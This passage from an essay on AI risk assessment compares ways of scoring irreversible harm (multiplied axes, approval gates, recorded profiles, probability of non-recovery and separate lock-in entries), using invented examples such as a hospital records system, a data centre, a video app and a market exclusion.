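| Inside severity: average magnitude and irreversibility, then multiply by likelihood | 7.5 | 13.5 | 15 |
| Inside severity: raise magnitude by one level if irreversibility is 4 or 5, then multiply by likelihood | 12 | 15 | 10 |
| Third multiplied axis | 12 | 60 | 25 |
| Gate beside an ordinary score | 12 | 12, needs approval | 5 |
| Probability of non-recovery if the harm occurs | 5% | 100% | 100%, but too trivial to assess |
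| Uncombined profile | 4, 3, 1 | 4, 3, 5 | 1, 5, 5 |

Multiplying ranks the typing error above losing every patient's records for a day, and averaging ranks it above losing them permanently. Raising severity by one level gives a sensible order, but only because the assessor chose a mild adjustment. Someone who sees B's score of 15 still cannot tell that the missing backup contributed to it.

Multiplication is a problem partly because the ratings are ranks, not amounts. A magnitude of 4 is not four times as bad as a magnitude of 1. On the severity scale that Vatanpour and colleagues use, each level is ten times as bad as the one below, so level 1 is worth 10 and level 4 is worth 10,000. With those values, A scores 30,000 and C scores 250. But the assessor would still multiply every permanent harm by five, whether it is a typing error or a death, and none of the reasons for giving irreversible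 harm extra weight supports a fixed multiple.

The gate selects only B. It fits the argument for a separate axis better than multiplication does, because irreversibility matters here only when the harm is large. Raters also only have to answer yes or no. The condition on magnitude is essential. Waghmare and Sufi's own gate has no such condition, so an agent must ask before sending an appointment reminder. They stress that reversibility cannot replace an assessment of severity.

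Nagaraj and Lee give another reason for a gate. If an irreversible harm only adds points to a score, a large enough benefit can always outweigh it. Some people think that no benefit can justify certain harms, and a rule that forbids an action, unlike a score, can express this view. But their example shows that such a rule may be unnecessary. Their limit on the average of the worst losses already required designers to prevent about 99 per cent of the irreversible transfers, whereas their separate rule on how often these could happen required only 90 per cent. With other figures, the separate rule could have been stricter. An organisation that measures its worst cases well may therefore not need a gate, but one that relies on a matrix does.

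The main weakness of a gate is that a harm with a magnitude of 2 never reaches senior managers, however permanent it is. This gives a busy assessor a reason to rate a harm 2 rather than 3. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises leaving a margin of safety for uncertainty when setting thresholds. Here that could mean requiring approval unless the assessor can rule out a magnitude of 3.

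A profile can record reversibility without setting a cutoff, and software security offers a precedent. Security teams rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). According to CERT/CC's *Recovery*, the system's Recovery metric records whether a system recovers from an attack automatically, needs a user's help or cannot recover. It is one of several supplemental metrics in version 4, which do not alter the score, according to INCIBE's *CVSS V4.0*. Teams that use it can see how hard recovery would be without anyone deciding how many points that is worth.

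But a profile does not specify a response. Two managers could read "4, 3, 5" and respond differently, and one in a hurry may not respond at all. The best design therefore seems to be a profile that shows managers why a risk needs attention, with a gate that ensures they consider it before anyone goes ahead.

### Irreversibility as a probability

The design that estimates a probability avoids arbitrary points. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply it to the most extreme risks. They consider three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people cannot recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They then split the probability of reaching at least one of these:

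P(permanent outcome) = P(catastrophe) × *I* + P(permanent outcome without a catastrophe)

Here *I* is the probability that a catastrophe, if it happens, leads to a permanent outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki estimate none of these quantities. With invented figures, if a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of happening, *I* is 20 per cent, and the chance of a permanent outcome without a catastrophe is 1 per cent, the total is 3 per cent. Multiplication is valid here because these are probabilities, not ranks. The formula also doesn't require the causes to be independent, because *I* is already conditional on the catastrophe.

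The last term matters because people could lose their influence gradually, without a catastrophe. An assessor who multiplied only the first two terms would leave out slow lock-in.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that *I* is a forecast made before the event, so it does not measure how permanent an existing loss is. They also warn that a failure to recover by some date does not prove that a loss is permanent. If a town has not rebuilt its hospital after ten years, an assessor should report that, and needs further reasons to claim that the town never will.

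*I* can also rise when people become safer. Suppose the hospital has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing its records, made up of an 8 per cent chance of a repairable loss and a 2 per cent chance of a permanent one. *I* is then 20 per cent. A new alarm cuts the chance of a repairable loss to 2 per cent and of a permanent one to 1 per cent. This raises *I* to 33 per cent, although the alarm has halved the chance of permanent loss. The hospital should therefore judge the alarm by the total, not by *I*.

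This approach suits a harm that starts with a definite event and ends in one of a few clear outcomes. It leaves out how bad the recoverable cases are. A disaster that killed a million people would add nothing to the total if civilisation recovered, so an assessor would have to rate that harm separately.

### Infrastructure, a preference and a market

The designs differ most on harms that lack a clear beginning. Three examples are a data centre that keeps a gas power station running, a video app that gives viewers like Maya a taste for angry political clips, and a small AI company that Meta shuts out of WhatsApp. The ratings in this table are invented, and someone else might reasonably choose others. The app has two ratings for irreversibility because the rating depends on whether viewers would accept an offer to reset their recommendations.

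| | Data centre | Video app | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude, likelihood, irreversibility | 3, 4, 4 | 2, 4, 2 or 5 | 3, 3, 4 |
| Magnitude raised one level if irreversibility is 4 or 5, times likelihood | 16 | 8 or 12 | 12 |
| Product of all three | 48 | 16 or 40 | 36 |
| Does the gate require approval? | Yes | No | Yes |

The data centre ranks first under every rule, but its magnitude is uncertain. *Expert Assessment* (2025), the review of environmental risks by Schön and colleagues, warns that companies mostly use AI to make existing industries more efficient, which can keep unsustainable ones going longer. An assessor who counts only the power station's emissions will miss this effect, and a reversibility rating will not correct the omission. The probability of non-recovery also helps little. It is close to 100 per cent for the carbon dioxide already emitted, but the town's growing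 dependence on the data centre's taxes has no single event from which to calculate it.

The designs give different results for the video app. Multiplication ranks it above the WhatsApp case if irreversibility is scored 5, and far below if it is scored 2. The gate doesn't apply at either score, because the assessor has judged the harm by its effect on one viewer. If the assessor counts millions of viewers, magnitude might be 3 or 4, and the gate would then apply whenever viewers would refuse a reset. Raman and colleagues count "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms" as an intolerable risk if the harm is severe. But Maya now welcomes the change, so the assessor has to decide whether her earlier or later wishes count. A profile can report both answers, but a design that produces one number makes the assessor pick one, and readers may never learn that there was a choice.

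The probability of non-recovery works best for the WhatsApp case, because the harm starts on a known date and regulators can ask how likely a company is to close before a final ruling. If the answer is 60 per cent for a small company and 2 per cent for OpenAI, the regulator can see which one needs protection. The gate gives a similar result if the assessor rates the two companies separately.

Irreversible market decisions are not always harmful. Jedlička notes that developers shape the market when they choose between publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and offering access only through their own service. Once others have copied published weights, nobody can recall them. That is a serious problem if the model helps people build weapons, but it also protects customers who don't want to depend on one provider, because the developer cannot later take the model away. On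 a form that rates only irreversibility, both effects would score 5, so the assessor has to list them separately and rate only the harm.

### Does lock-in need its own entry?

All these ratings describe a single moment, but lock-in makes harm harder to reverse over time. For example, the hospital's cost of returning patients to the telephone rose from £46,000 after twelve months to £128,000 after eighteen. If the hospital could never spend more than £100,000 on this, it could have returned them after twelve months but not after eighteen.

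A gate based on current irreversibility fails here. At twelve months the hospital can still afford to reverse the change, so the gate does not apply. By eighteen months it applies, but the hospital can no longer afford the remedy. Rating the system more often would help a little, but the warning sign at twelve months was the rise in cost, which had nearly quadrupled in half a year.

A risk matrix cannot add up small risks, a limitation noted in an international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote. Counting irreversible actions isn't enough either. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) shows that the chance of an irreversible loss rises with the number of actions, even when each one carries little risk. If each action independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing such a loss, an agent that takes 580 actions a year has a 5.6 per cent chance of causing at least one that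 year, and ten such agents have a 44 per cent chance. This is a good reason to rate likelihood for a whole fleet over a whole year. But this accumulation of risk isn't lock-in, because the last action is no harder to undo than the first.

Under lock-in, harm can grow while leaving becomes less attractive. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts Arthur's model of adoption to people who delegate their work to AI. In the model, the value of delegating is the success rate divided by the effort required, plus a benefit for each other person who delegates. The success rate falls as more people delegate, because errors spread and fewer people can spot them.

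Suppose the first person to delegate work to an AI system succeeds 90 per cent of the time with one unit of effort. Working without AI always succeeds but takes two units. Before any others join, the value of each option is its success rate divided by effort, so delegating is worth 0.9 and working unaided is worth 0.5, a difference of 0.4. Each further user lowers the success rate of delegated work by 0.4 percentage points but adds 0.005 to the value of delegating. After 100 more users have joined, delegated work fails half the time, yet delegating is worth 1.0 and its advantage has grown to 0.5, so each person still has a reason to delegate. An assessor who rated the system only at the start would have misjudged both the magnitude of the harm and its reversibility.

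How quickly reversibility falls is an empirical question, and models can exaggerate it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) describes a threshold in AI capability beyond which people's skills collapse. In its model, a society that delegates to AI for ten years would need centuries of practice without it to recover. That result depends heavily on the assumed rate at which education can restore a skill that has almost disappeared. The colonoscopy studies provide no evidence of such slow recovery, though they followed working doctors for months rather than a society for a decade. The paper's advice to hold regular drills without AI is sensible even if recovery would take years rather than centuries.

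Lock-in should therefore have its own entry in an assessment, but not its own score. The entry should state what going back would require now, how fast those requirements are growing, the last date on which the people responsible could still manage it, and who would have to act together. It should also name the better alternative that people stand to lose. The gate can then use that date. If going back will stop being feasible before the next review, senior managers have to decide now whether to go back.

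A separate entry for reversibility also stops a quick recovery from hiding a slow change. In May 2010, American share prices fell sharply as trading algorithms reacted to one another, wiping out almost $1 trillion, and then rebounded, within half an hour. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that the shift to automated trading behind the crash had taken years. An assessor could fairly rate the fall in prices as reversible, but the market's dependence on the algorithms would need its own entry because it remained after prices recovered.
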